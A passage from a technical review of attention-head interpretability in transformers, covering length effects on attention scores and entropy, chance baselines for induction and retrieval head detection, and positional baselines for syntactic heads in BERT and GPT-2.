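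In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a third answer by placing the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions. As the text gets longer, the nearest keys get closer to the query, and the multiplier has to grow as n^(2/(d−1)) to distinguish them. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 11 dimensions, the multiplier would have to grow by a factor of 1.58, compared with 1.33 if it grew as log n. In 65 dimensions, the factor would be only 1.07.

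Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that these results fit together once the near competitors are counted. For each gap t, N(t) is the number of positions whose logits are within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t. In the first example, every distractor has a gap of 5, so the critical value is log(n)/5. It reaches 1, the multiplier of an ordinary head, at 148 positions, almost exactly where the target's weight drops below one half.

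Hayase and Karakida then tested powers of log n in two real models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, run on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window, prediction error was lowest with a power of about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. Gap counts, which use only the attention scores, gave similar values of about 2.3 and 1.75. In a small GPT model that learned a separate multiplier for each position, the best-fitting power was between 0.35 and 0.46, and the gap counts gave 0.52 to 0.69. The exact powers are uncertain because the gap counts for Qwen used only four or five documents from each dataset. But the power is clearly above 1 in Qwen and below 1 in the GPT model, so dividing a score by one standard function of length would not correct it in both models.

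Heads within one model also differ. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own length scaling. The heads learned distinct patterns, and a simple log n curve fitted many of them poorly. Some form of scaling does seem to help retrieval. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model had to find a sentence planted in long texts. A constant multiplier of 1.5 improved its performance at long lengths, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of position improved it further.

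### Entropy at different lengths

Entropy has a ceiling of log n, so a raw value from a short text can't be compared with one from a long text. The head in the first table illustrates this:

| Measure | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.34 | 2.51 | 6.40 | 9.15 |
| Ceiling, log n | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 9.21 |
| Entropy / log n | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

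Dividing entropy by log n puts every length on a scale from 0 to 1, and the base of the logarithm cancels. The result still depends on length, rising from 0.15 to 0.99 as n grows for a head whose preference never changes. Vasylenko and colleagues proved that with softmax and bounded logits it always tends to 1. If the logits lie between m and M, no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n, so entropy is at least log n − (M − m). The normalized value is therefore at least 1 − (M − m)/log n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

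A head with a value of 0.99 can therefore still strongly prefer one position. At 10,000 positions, this head's attention looks almost perfectly even, but its target gets 146 times as much as it would under an even split.

For a head that attends equally to a fixed number of tokens, dividing entropy by log n creates a false downward trend as length increases. If the head attends to 10 tokens, its raw entropy is 2.30 at every length, but the divided value falls from 0.50 with 100 positions to 0.25 with 10,000. Raw entropy is the better measure for such a head. Standard softmax can only approximate this attention pattern, but Vasylenko and colleagues studied an alternative called entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score below a threshold. Adding low-scoring tokens can then leave the other weights unchanged, so neither the dispersion theorem nor the limit of 1 applies.

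### Opposite trends in the same data

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, gave four language models a question, the fact that answered it, and increasing amounts of background text. As the number of competing tokens rose about 110-fold and the fact stayed the same, the heads became much worse at finding the fact by two measures. Averaged over all heads, the attention on the fact fell to 0.435 of its original value. The share of the fact's tokens among the 64 most-attended positions fell by 63.8 percentage points.

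Pairwise ranking improved over the same range. The probability that a given competitor got at least as much attention as a token of the fact fell from 0.44–0.48 to 0.17–0.23, depending on the model. This corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.54, barely above chance, to about 0.8. Lift must also have risen, by a rough estimate more than tenfold, because the even share shrank far more than the attention on the fact did.

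The measured score fell by 63.8 points, but the chance value of a top-64 score probably fell by more. The shortest prompts had only about 33 competing tokens, plus the fact, the instructions and the question, so 64 positions chosen at random would have covered most of the fact. In the longest prompts, they would have covered less than 2% of it.

The pairwise ranking likely improved because the added competitors were easier. They come from unrelated background text, whereas the original ones come from the same short story as the fact. All four models' answers still got worse, with a higher loss on the correct answer, so the rising AUROC here does not show that long texts are harmless.

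Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, found a case where the preference itself weakens. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the document in its context that answers a query. They used 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000 in testing. The attention values below are medians for the six heads in layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal. The last two columns are calculated from those medians, counting each document as one unit.

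| Documents | Attention on the right document | Lift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.823 | 412 | 2,320 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 478 | 915 |
| 2,500 | 0.102 | 255 | 284 |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 90 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 18 | 18 |

Between 500 and 1,000 documents, lift rises while the odds ratio falls by more than half. Lift rises because its ceiling is 500 in the smaller collection and 1,000 in the larger.

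Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to attention dilution, but their own breakdown shows that the number of documents explains less of it than this name suggests. The odds of attending to the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew 20 times larger, which accounts for a factor of 20 and would alone have left the right document with a weight of about 0.19. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a fall in the document's score relative to the others.

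Some of that factor comes from the way the collections were built. The full collection contains 24 deliberately confusing documents for each query, while the 500-document version is a random selection that contains an average of 0.25 per query. Their share of the documents is therefore about five times higher in the full collection, which could explain at most a factor of 5. The rest must involve the query, because the right document's highest logit fell from 25.3 to 13.9 even though its keys hardly depend on the size of the collection, since documents can't attend to one another in this model. The attention layers before layer 19 had probably mixed content from the wrong documents into the query.

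Six other heads in the same layer act as sinks. In a collection of N documents, they give the right document exactly 1/N of their attention, so their lift is 1 at every size. Gollapudi and colleagues left these heads out because including them would have hidden most of the collapse. They also trained a version with SSMax. With 10,000 documents, attention on the right document was about 11 times higher than without SSMax, though still only 1.9%, and the share of queries answered correctly rose from 0.2% to about 17%.

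### Reporting by length

In a causal model, the queries in a single 1,000-token text can attend to between 1 and 1,000 positions. If each query had one target with a margin of 5, the average weight on the target would be 0.30, but the last query's weight on its target would be only 0.13. Two studies of the same mechanism in the same model could therefore report different averages just because one used longer texts.

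The simplest remedy is to bin the queries by number of visible positions, for example 64 to 127, 128 to 255 and so on, so that the even share varies by no more than a factor of two within each bin. For each bin, readers need the number of queries, the average score, the average baseline and the typical number of targets, which are enough to estimate what another correction would have shown. Lengths beyond the model's training range should have their own bins, because a falling score there may reflect unfamiliar positions as well as extra distractors.

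Bins still compare different queries, and late queries may differ from early ones in more than context length. A matched design avoids this by keeping the query and target fixed and changing only the amount of other text. Mudarisov and colleagues used one to measure how many of the most-attended tokens each head must keep for the model's prediction error to stay within 5% of normal. They scored the same last 128 tokens of each document with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context. For Llama-3-8B on web text, the number rose from 10 with the shortest context to 57 with the longest, but fell from 3.9% to 2.8% as a share of the context. When they scored every token in the 2,048-token context instead, the number was 30, because many of those tokens had much less text before them.

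Researchers can also match lengths without rerunning the model. They take the target and a fixed number of distractors chosen at random from the visible positions, say 99, and rescale those 100 weights to sum to 1. Softmax preserves the ratios between weights, so the result is what the head would have produced from the same logits with only those 100 positions. In the first example, it is 0.60 whether the original text had 100 positions or 10,000. Averaging over many random draws reduces the noise from the choice of distractors. But the method removes only the effect of the number of distractors. If the extra text has altered the query in earlier layers, as seems to have happened in the document-retrieval model, the rescaled weight will still fall with length, which correctly reflects the changed query.

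## What counts as chance when researchers look for induction heads and retrieval heads?

Researchers identify induction heads and retrieval heads mainly by their agreement scores. Both copy from earlier text. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B, which helps the model predict B again. A retrieval head copies a fact from a long text into the answer to a question. The chance values below follow from the design of each test.

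### The repeated-token test for induction

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviors on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying). As in the earlier test by Elhage and colleagues, the tokens are random so that ordinary word statistics can't help.

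The prefix-matching test uses 10 sequences of 101 tokens. Each has a start-of-sequence token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times, with the most and least common tokens left out of the draw. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to its targets in the earlier repeats. The start token is included because it can serve as an attention sink, and without it some heads that match prefixes in real text would get unusually low scores.

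The first token with an earlier copy is at position 27. It can attend to 27 positions, so attention spread evenly gives its target a weight of 1/27, or 0.037. The last token can attend to all 101 positions, so its target gets 0.0099. If each token has one target, the average target weight over the last three repeats is 0.018.

Tokens in the third repeat have two earlier copies, however, and tokens in the fourth have three. A head's weights from one token sum to 1, so it can't give each of three targets a weight of 1. The highest possible score therefore depends on how researchers combine the weights:

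| How the weights are combined | Chance | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all target weights | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| Average for each token, then across tokens | 0.018 | 0.61 |
| Sum for each token, then average across tokens | 0.031 | 1 |
| Latest earlier copy only | 0.018 | 1 |

Olsson and colleagues' description fits the first row best. There are 75 tokens with at least one earlier copy and 150 target weights, so even a perfect head averages 75/150, or 0.50. A head that scored 0.45 would be close to perfect, but a reader who assumed a maximum of 1 would think it put less than half of its attention on the right tokens. Rescaling also has to use the real maximum, which gives (0.45 − 0.015)/(0.50 − 0.015) = 0.90, whereas the usual formula, with 1 in place of 0.50, gives 0.44.

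### Which token is the target?

Papers that report a prefix-matching score don't all describe the same target token. Olsson and colleagues explain that in a sequence A B ... A, an induction head at the second A attends to B. But their formal definition describes earlier tokens "that were followed by" the current one, which literally means the token before the first A. Their change log shows that this wording dates from a correction in September 2022. The original wording, tokens "preceded by the current token", picks out B, so the correction seems to have introduced the mistake. The test itself probably measures attention to B, because induction heads would score close to zero if it measured attention to the token before the first A.

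Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the score as attention from the second A to the first A itself. That would measure whether a head finds duplicates, and a head that attended only to B would score zero. Yet the score rises in two heads of their small language model at the same stage of training as the model gets better at using its context, which is what one would expect if the code measured attention to B. The description alone is therefore not enough to determine which token the code uses.

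Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, state clearly that they score the token after the earlier copy.

A uniform baseline can't reveal this kind of mistake, because uniform attention gives the same weight to A, the token before it and the token after it. A score on the wrong token therefore has the same chance value as a score on the right one.

### Chance in later versions of the test

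The three studies also use different sequences. This table gives the chance value with one target per scored token:

| Study | Sequence | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Start token, then 25 tokens four times (101 in total) | 0.018 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 128 tokens, with one A in each half | 0.011 |
| Pouw and colleagues | 50 tokens four times (200 in total) | 0.009 |

The chance value for Hoogland and colleagues assumes that the second A is equally likely to be anywhere in the second half. The differences in chance level hardly matter for a strong head, since a score of 0.5 is far above chance in all three tests. They matter more for a weak head, since a score of 0.03 is 1.7 times chance in the first test and 3.3 times chance in the last. The repeated sequences also put the latest target at a fixed distance, 24 or 49 positions back, so a head that always attended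 that far back would score well without matching any tokens. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this by placing the tokens at random.

Pouw and colleagues studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on a mix of speech and text. They ran the test with text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of both, and mostly the same heads scored highly each time. They then scored the heads on 120 real prompts in which the model had to read a sentence aloud after two examples. The number of visible tokens varies in these prompts, so they used a different baseline. For each token with an earlier copy, they compared the attention on the target with the attention on one randomly chosen earlier token.

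This random-token baseline adjusts for length automatically. If a token can see n positions including its own, the average weight on a randomly chosen earlier token other than the target is

(1 − weight on the target − weight on itself) / (n − 2)

which is close to 1/n for a head that attends little to either. The ratio of the two scores is therefore similar to the odds ratio. A single draw per token is noisy, especially when a sink holds most of the attention, but the noise shrinks over many tokens and prompts.

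Pouw and colleagues selected the 50 highest-scoring heads for speech and the 50 highest for text. The two lists shared 25 heads, whereas two random lists of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share between two and three on average. Switching off the heads on either list greatly reduced the model's ability to learn the task from the examples, while switching off 50 random heads had little effect. The comparison with random heads is important because a top-50 list always contains 50 heads, whether or not they score above chance.

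### How the retrieval score works

The standard test for retrieval heads plants a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, one needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold:

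- The position with the head's largest attention weight is inside the needle.
- The token at that position is the same as the token that the model is writing.

The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies in this way. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same definition and averages the score over tests.

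Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 needle positions. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed, depending on the model, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero.

An average of 0.1 could come from a head that copies a tenth of the needle in every test or from one that copies all of it in a tenth of the tests. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In one long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads did so in every test.

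The score also depends on whether the model answers correctly. If the model writes the wrong word, no head gets credit for copying the right one, even if it attended strongly to the needle. A fall in a head's score at 50,000 tokens could therefore come from a failure elsewhere in the model.

### What does a threshold of 0.1 mean?

If each needle token occurs once in the needle, only one of the n positions in the context earns credit for each token the model writes. A head whose top position is random therefore has a 1/n chance of earning credit. Averaged over the 20 context lengths that Wu and colleagues used, this chance is about 0.0001. A threshold of 0.1 is roughly 900 times higher.

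Some researchers use a looser test that gives credit if the top position is anywhere in the needle, whatever the model is writing. Chance is then the number of needle tokens divided by the context length. For a 10-token needle:

| Test | Context length | Chance | 0.1 as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the needle | 1,000 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Anywhere in the needle | 8,192 | 0.0012 | 82 |
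| Same token as the output | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| Same token as the output | 8,192 | 0.00012 | 819 |

The same threshold is about eight times stricter, relative to chance, at 8,192 tokens than at 1,000. A threshold of 0.01 would be no higher than chance for the looser test at 1,000 tokens, but 82 times chance for the stricter test at 8,192. Readers need to know the test and the context length to interpret either threshold.

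With a threshold of 0.1, systematic attention patterns are a bigger worry than luck. In 100 samples of the looser test at 1,024 tokens, a head with a random top position has less than a one in 100 million chance of exceeding the threshold. But the top positions of real heads aren't random. A head that always attends most to the first token scores zero at any length, which may be why so many heads score zero. Another head might attend to any unusual string, and a needle often differs from the surrounding text. That head could pass the threshold even if the question had no effect on its attention, so the relevant baseline for it is how much attention the needle gets when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

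*LOGO* (2024), a method for training models on long texts, still uses the 0.1 threshold to remove heads that score at or near zero, then averages the scores of the 10 best remaining heads. This average describes the model's strongest heads rather than its typical ones, and a model with more heads has more chances to produce a high-scoring one.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, also used a cutoff of 0.1. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters that divided the same attention budget into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. After training on long texts, an average of 7.0 of the 96 heads passed in the narrowest version, 8.3 of 48 in the middle one and 6.3 of 24 in the widest. The number of retrieval heads barely changed, but their share rose from 7% to 26%. The common finding that about 5% of heads are retrieval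 heads therefore depends partly on how many heads the designers gave the model. Tokui and colleagues counted only heads in full-attention layers. The other three quarters of the layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and including their heads would have lowered every share.

### Scoring attention from the question

A model can use a passage without copying its words, for example by paraphrasing it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore score each head by adding up the attention that each question token gives to the relevant passages, then averaging over the question's tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a score equal to those passages' share of the visible text. In a 32,000-token context, that is about 0.016 for a 500-token passage and 0.063 for a 2,000-token one. Heads tested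 on the same examples have nearly the same baseline, so ranking them is fair, but a single threshold would be further above chance on some datasets than on others.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the original retrieval score in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The two methods shared 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Random lists of these sizes would share about 1 and 4 heads, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but they select substantially different heads. Switching off the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the top 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage, even though they had been identified using the needle test. The query-focused heads were identified using just 70 examples of a different task, answering questions about long chat histories.

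Zhang and colleagues also correct for text that attracts attention whatever the question is. When they use the selected heads to rank passages, they replace the question with "N/A", measure the attention on each passage again and subtract it from the original score. They don't use this correction to choose the heads, but the same subtraction could identify a head that attends to the needle only because the needle looks odd.

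### Do different detectors find the same heads?

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, gives the most detailed evidence here on how much a list of retrieval heads depends on the method. Bayram tested whether models have fewer retrieval heads when developers raise the base of their rotary position embedding (RoPE) to help them handle longer texts. RoPE marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors at different speeds, and the base controls how slow the slowest rotations are.

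The needle was a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase, placed in text from old books. Bayram used the looser test, with 100 samples at lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and a threshold of 0.1. The three counts for each model come from three random seeds, and the shares come from the first seed.

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 42, 36, 33 | 4.1% |
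| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47, 49, 50 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59, 58, 63 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87, 81, 85 | 8.5% |

LLaMA-2 had the lowest base and the fewest retrieval heads on every seed, so a higher base doesn't seem to prevent retrieval heads from forming. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base.

Across all of Bayram's experiments, the number of heads found in OLMo ranges from 81 to 95. Bayram attributes this mainly to different context lengths and thresholds, but in the table the count ranges from 81 to 87 when only the random seed changes. Numerical precision also had a small effect. With 2,048-token texts, Bayram found 87 heads using 8-bit weights and 90 using 16-bit weights, and 86 heads were on both lists.

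Bayram also counted retrieval heads at 45 points during OLMo's training. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. The paper does not explain why these later counts are so much higher than the 81 to 95 heads in the finished model. Until someone does, the timing of the rise is more informative than the counts.

Changing the detector altered the lists far more than changing the seed or precision did. Bayram's second detector gives the model the correct answer and measures attention from each answer token back to the needle. The two detectors' lists overlapped by 22% in Qwen and 47% in OLMo, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads on either list. For lists of equal size, this means 36% of the heads on one Qwen list were also on the other, and 64% for OLMo. Random lists of about this size would share roughly 8%.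 Both detectors therefore pick up something real, but most of the Qwen heads that one detector finds are missing from the other's list.

### What happened when Bayram switched heads off

Bayram switched off all the detected heads in two models and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen undetected heads. The values are the share of passphrases the model reproduced exactly, in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

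| Model | Heads switched off | Before | Retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The detected heads matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't show that each of them matters or that the list is complete. Qwen still answered 58% of the questions, perhaps because the detector missed some of the heads it uses for retrieval. The random heads matched the retrieval heads in number but not necessarily in layer, and minor damage may not show up on a task that the model solves perfectly. Wu and colleagues found the same broad pattern. Turning off the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's needle score below 50, while turning off random heads had a much smaller effect.

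Bayram also damaged heads more selectively, by zeroing some of the 128 numbers in their position-coded vectors. In OLMo's 30 highest-scoring heads, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating numbers cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random ones cut it only to 0.98. Zeroing 16 slow ones cut it to 0.885 in OLMo and about 0.31 in Qwen. Slow rotation distinguishes positions that are far apart, so it makes sense that long-range retrieval depends on it.

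The effect depended heavily on how many heads Bayram damaged. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, removing the slowly rotating numbers from 30 of the 101 detected heads reduced accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points more than removing fast ones. With 51 heads the difference was 58.5 points, and with all 101 it was 97.5. Researchers who tested only the top 30 heads could have concluded that slow rotation hardly matters in this model.

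In Mistral-7B, the choice of detector affected the control. When Bayram used the looser detector to select half of the retrieval heads, removing their slow numbers lowered accuracy by 20.5 points more than removing their fast ones. But doing the same to supposedly non-retrieval heads cut accuracy to 0.585, which suggested that the effect wasn't specific to retrieval heads. With heads selected by the second detector, accuracy collapsed completely, while the control stayed at 1.00. The looser detector had probably left important retrieval heads in the control group.

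### An effect that disappeared within layers

Bayram also compared the size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads, which earlier work treats as a sign of how useful each part of the vector is. In LLaMA-2, the retrieval heads' weights averaged about 0.47 standard deviations larger. A standard t-test, which treats all 1,024 heads as independent, gave p = 0.000007. But heads in the same layer share inputs and tend to resemble one another. If retrieval heads are concentrated in layers where all the heads have large query weights, a difference between layers will look like a difference between types of head.

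To check for this, Bayram shuffled the retrieval and non-retrieval labels 10,000 times within each layer, so every layer kept its number of retrieval heads. The p-value for LLaMA-2 rose to 0.43, so the layers could account for its difference in query weights. This test did not address whether the heads retrieve. In OLMo, a difference of almost the same size, 0.50 standard deviations, remained significant (p = 0.0001). Qwen's retrieval heads had smaller query weights than its other heads, by 0.49 standard deviations (p = 0.0003).

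Bayram counts LLaMA-3.1 as showing no effect because its p-value was at least 0.9997 on every seed. But if the labels were unrelated to query weights within layers, a p-value that close to 1 would be as unlikely as one equally close to 0. The shuffled labels probably produced a larger difference than the real ones because the shuffles preserve the differences between layers. If so, LLaMA-3.1's retrieval heads have smaller query weights than other heads in the same layers. Bayram's layer-adjusted correlation between query weights and retrieval score was −0.15, which is consistent with this.

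## When is a fixed positional rule the right baseline?

In Bayram's comparison of query weights, a difference between layers looked like a difference between types of head. Distance can mislead in a similar way, since a head may seem to find adjectives only because it always attends to the previous token.

For each of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of the attention joins two words with a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its object. They left out attention to the first token, which received 57% of the total on average. The head with the highest share, 42%, simply attends to the previous token. Its pattern also varied less from sentence to sentence than any other head's.

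In the Wikipedia text, adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being linked, and the head also scored 42%. A 28-word sentence, about the average length here, has 27 links among its 378 pairs of words, so the background frequency is about 7%. The head therefore scores about six times the background frequency, but no better than the rule "always pick the previous token".

### Why distance is a confounder

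Across all heads, Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of −0.73 between a head's average attention distance and its agreement with grammar, so heads that attend to nearby tokens tend to agree more. In a linear fit, distance alone would account for about half of the variation in agreement between heads (0.73² = 0.53).

The probability that two tokens are grammatically linked drops from 0.42 when they are adjacent to 0.07 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 10. Any head that attends to nearby tokens will therefore attend to many linked words. But a head that tracks grammar will also attend to nearby tokens, because linked words are 3.89 tokens apart on average. Distance is a confounder because a correlation between attention and grammatical links fits both explanations.

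The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Agreement was highest in layers 2 to 4, where attention also spans the shortest distances. This peak could reflect grammatical processing, short-range attention or both.

### What BERT's heads find beyond position

The usual positional baseline for grammar comes from Voita, Talbot and colleagues' 2019 study of translation models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. For each grammatical relation, they scored a rule that always picks the most common relative position of the two words. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than this baseline.

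Three studies made similar comparisons for BERT, treating the word that a head attends to most as its answer:

- Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compared the best of 144 heads for each relation with the best fixed offset, on text from the Wall Street Journal.
- Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used the larger BERT, with 384 heads, and ignored the direction of each link.
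- Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, chose heads on one set of sentences and scored them on another.

Each cell gives the best single head's accuracy in percent, followed by the positional baseline. For Limisiewicz and colleagues, the table gives the better of the two directions of attention.

| Relation | Clark and colleagues | Htut and colleagues | Limisiewicz and colleagues |
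|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 84.9 / 39.2 |
| Noun and determiner | 94.3 / 51.7 | 96.3 / 56.7 | 95.2 / 56.5 |
| Preposition and its noun | 76.3 / 34.6 | 88.8 / 38.7 | 83.0 / 36.4 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 62.7 / 45.8 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 90.6 / 78.3 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 62.0 / 48.7 |
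| Parts of a compound noun | 70.4 / 70.2 | not listed | 83.2 / 75.8 |

Attention heads beat the fixed-offset baseline by 39 to 50 points on objects, determiners and prepositions, and by 13 to 20 points on subjects. The margin is only 5 to 13 points for adjectives and adverbs, and in one study it is close to zero for compound nouns. Raw accuracy alone doesn't show these differences. In the first column, heads score about the same on adjectives (75.6%) as on prepositions (76.3%), but a fixed offset already gets 68.3% of the adjectives right and only 34.6% of the prepositions.

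Htut and colleagues picked the best head on the same sentences they used to score it, which gives the heads an advantage over the baseline. The third column avoids this, and its margins for objects and determiners are about the same, so selecting heads that did well by luck can't explain them. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that 10 annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the baseline, on average, for relations within a clause. However, they first changed the annotation in three places to fit patterns they had seen in BERT's attention. Without those changes, the accuracy of their best combination of heads for subjects falls from 76.0% to 70.1%, which is still far above the baseline.

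That combination averages the attention of up to four heads. For adjectives, one head finds the noun when it is at most two positions away, and another finds it at greater distances. Averaging purely positional heads could not outperform the best offset, because the average would still peak at the same relative position every time.

### How large a margin is enough?

A head cannot beat a baseline by 10 points if the baseline is already above 90%. In Clark and colleagues' data, a fixed offset gets 91.4% of verb particles right, because a particle such as *up* in *give up* usually follows the verb directly. The best head gets 99.1%, which is only 7.7 points higher but removes 90% of the baseline's errors. By the same measure, the best head for determiners removes 88% of the errors and the best head for subjects removes 24%.

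It also matters whether "10% higher" means 10 percentage points or 10% of the baseline, and Voita and colleagues don't specify which. They report four results for adverbs, from two directions of attention and two sets of training data. None is at least 10 points above its baseline, but three are more than 10% higher in proportion to it. For example, 52% is 6 points above a baseline of 46%, or 13% higher.

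The baseline has to be computed on the same kind of text as the score. In the English–Russian translation models, the best head for attending from adjectives to their nouns has an accuracy of 82% in the model trained on one corpus and 81% in the model trained on film subtitles. The positional baselines are 72% and 80%, so the best head beats the baseline by 10 points in the first model and by only 1 point in the second.

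The annotation scheme can change the baseline even more. For words that introduce a subordinate clause, such as *because*, the fixed offset scores 14.5% in Clark and colleagues' paper and 53.7% in Htut and colleagues' paper. The second score is probably higher because Htut and colleagues' annotation scheme also counts the *to* of an infinitive, which usually comes right before its verb.

### Whole trees and an untrained BERT

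A parse tree links all the words of a sentence, so its natural positional baseline is also a tree. A right-branching tree links each word to the next. If direction doesn't count, this baseline's score is the share of grammatical links that join adjacent words.

Htut and colleagues used this baseline when looking for a head that parses whole sentences. They computed a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total attention that connects every word without loops. The best heads scored only slightly above the right-branching tree, even though the method, unlike the baseline, was given each sentence's true root. For adjectives and adverbs, heads had narrowly beaten the fixed offsets when each word was linked separately to its most-attended word, but they no longer did so with the spanning tree.

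Other single-head results are similar. In Clark and colleagues' study, the best attention head matched 34.5% of all grammatical heads (the word that each word depends on), compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Limisiewicz and colleagues built trees from one BERT attention head and got 37.2%, compared with 35.5% for a right-branching tree that also received the true root. Combining 48 attention heads raised their score to 52.0%, so the grammatical information in BERT's attention is spread over many specialised heads.

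Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights. Its best heads scored between 11% and 22%, depending on the relation. These scores were below the positional baseline for 14 of the 15 relations, so beating an untrained model is a much easier test than beating a fixed offset.

Clark and colleagues saw the same gap when they trained small parsers on different inputs:

| Input to the parser | Grammatical heads found |
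|---|---|
| None (always pick the word to the right) | 26% |
| Attention from a BERT with mostly random weights, plus word vectors | 30% |
| Distance between the words, plus word vectors | 58% |
| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| BERT's attention, plus word vectors | 77% |

The random BERT kept its trained word and position embeddings, but its attention was nearly useless for parsing. Trained attention scores 47 points higher than the random BERT's attention and 19 points higher than a baseline that uses word vectors and distance. The 19-point gap is the better estimate of what attention contributes beyond position.

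### When a fixed offset is too weak

A fixed offset is a strong baseline only when most targets are at the same distance. Adverbial clauses, such as *because I forgot them* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*, can start almost anywhere relative to the main verb. In Htut and colleagues' data, the best offset scores only 10.2% on them, below even untrained BERT's 13.3%. Trained BERT's 26.6% is therefore weak evidence about the role of position, even though it is more than twice the baseline.

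Scores for rare relations can also rest on very few examples. For clauses that serve as subjects, fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another appeared to raise accuracy from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every score reported for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the test set probably contains only 27 examples of it, and the improvement is a difference of four examples.

For relations without a typical offset, picking the nearest plausible candidate is a better baseline than a fixed offset. Clark and colleagues tested whether heads link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. The best BERT head reached 65%, slightly below a simple rule-based system at 69%. The head does more than find the nearest mention, but comparing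 it with that rule alone would have made it look much more impressive.

Word order also changes the baseline. In a multilingual BERT, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that combinations of heads beat the fixed offsets by 20 points in English (73.2% against 52.8%) and by 8 in Turkish (68.0% against 60.0%). In Korean, the combinations scored 9 points lower than the offsets (32.4% against 41.8%). The results in the English table may therefore not carry over to other languages, for which there is less evidence. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on grammar in transformers in *The Grammar of Transformers* and found that 69% covered only English.

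### Comparing tokens at the same distance

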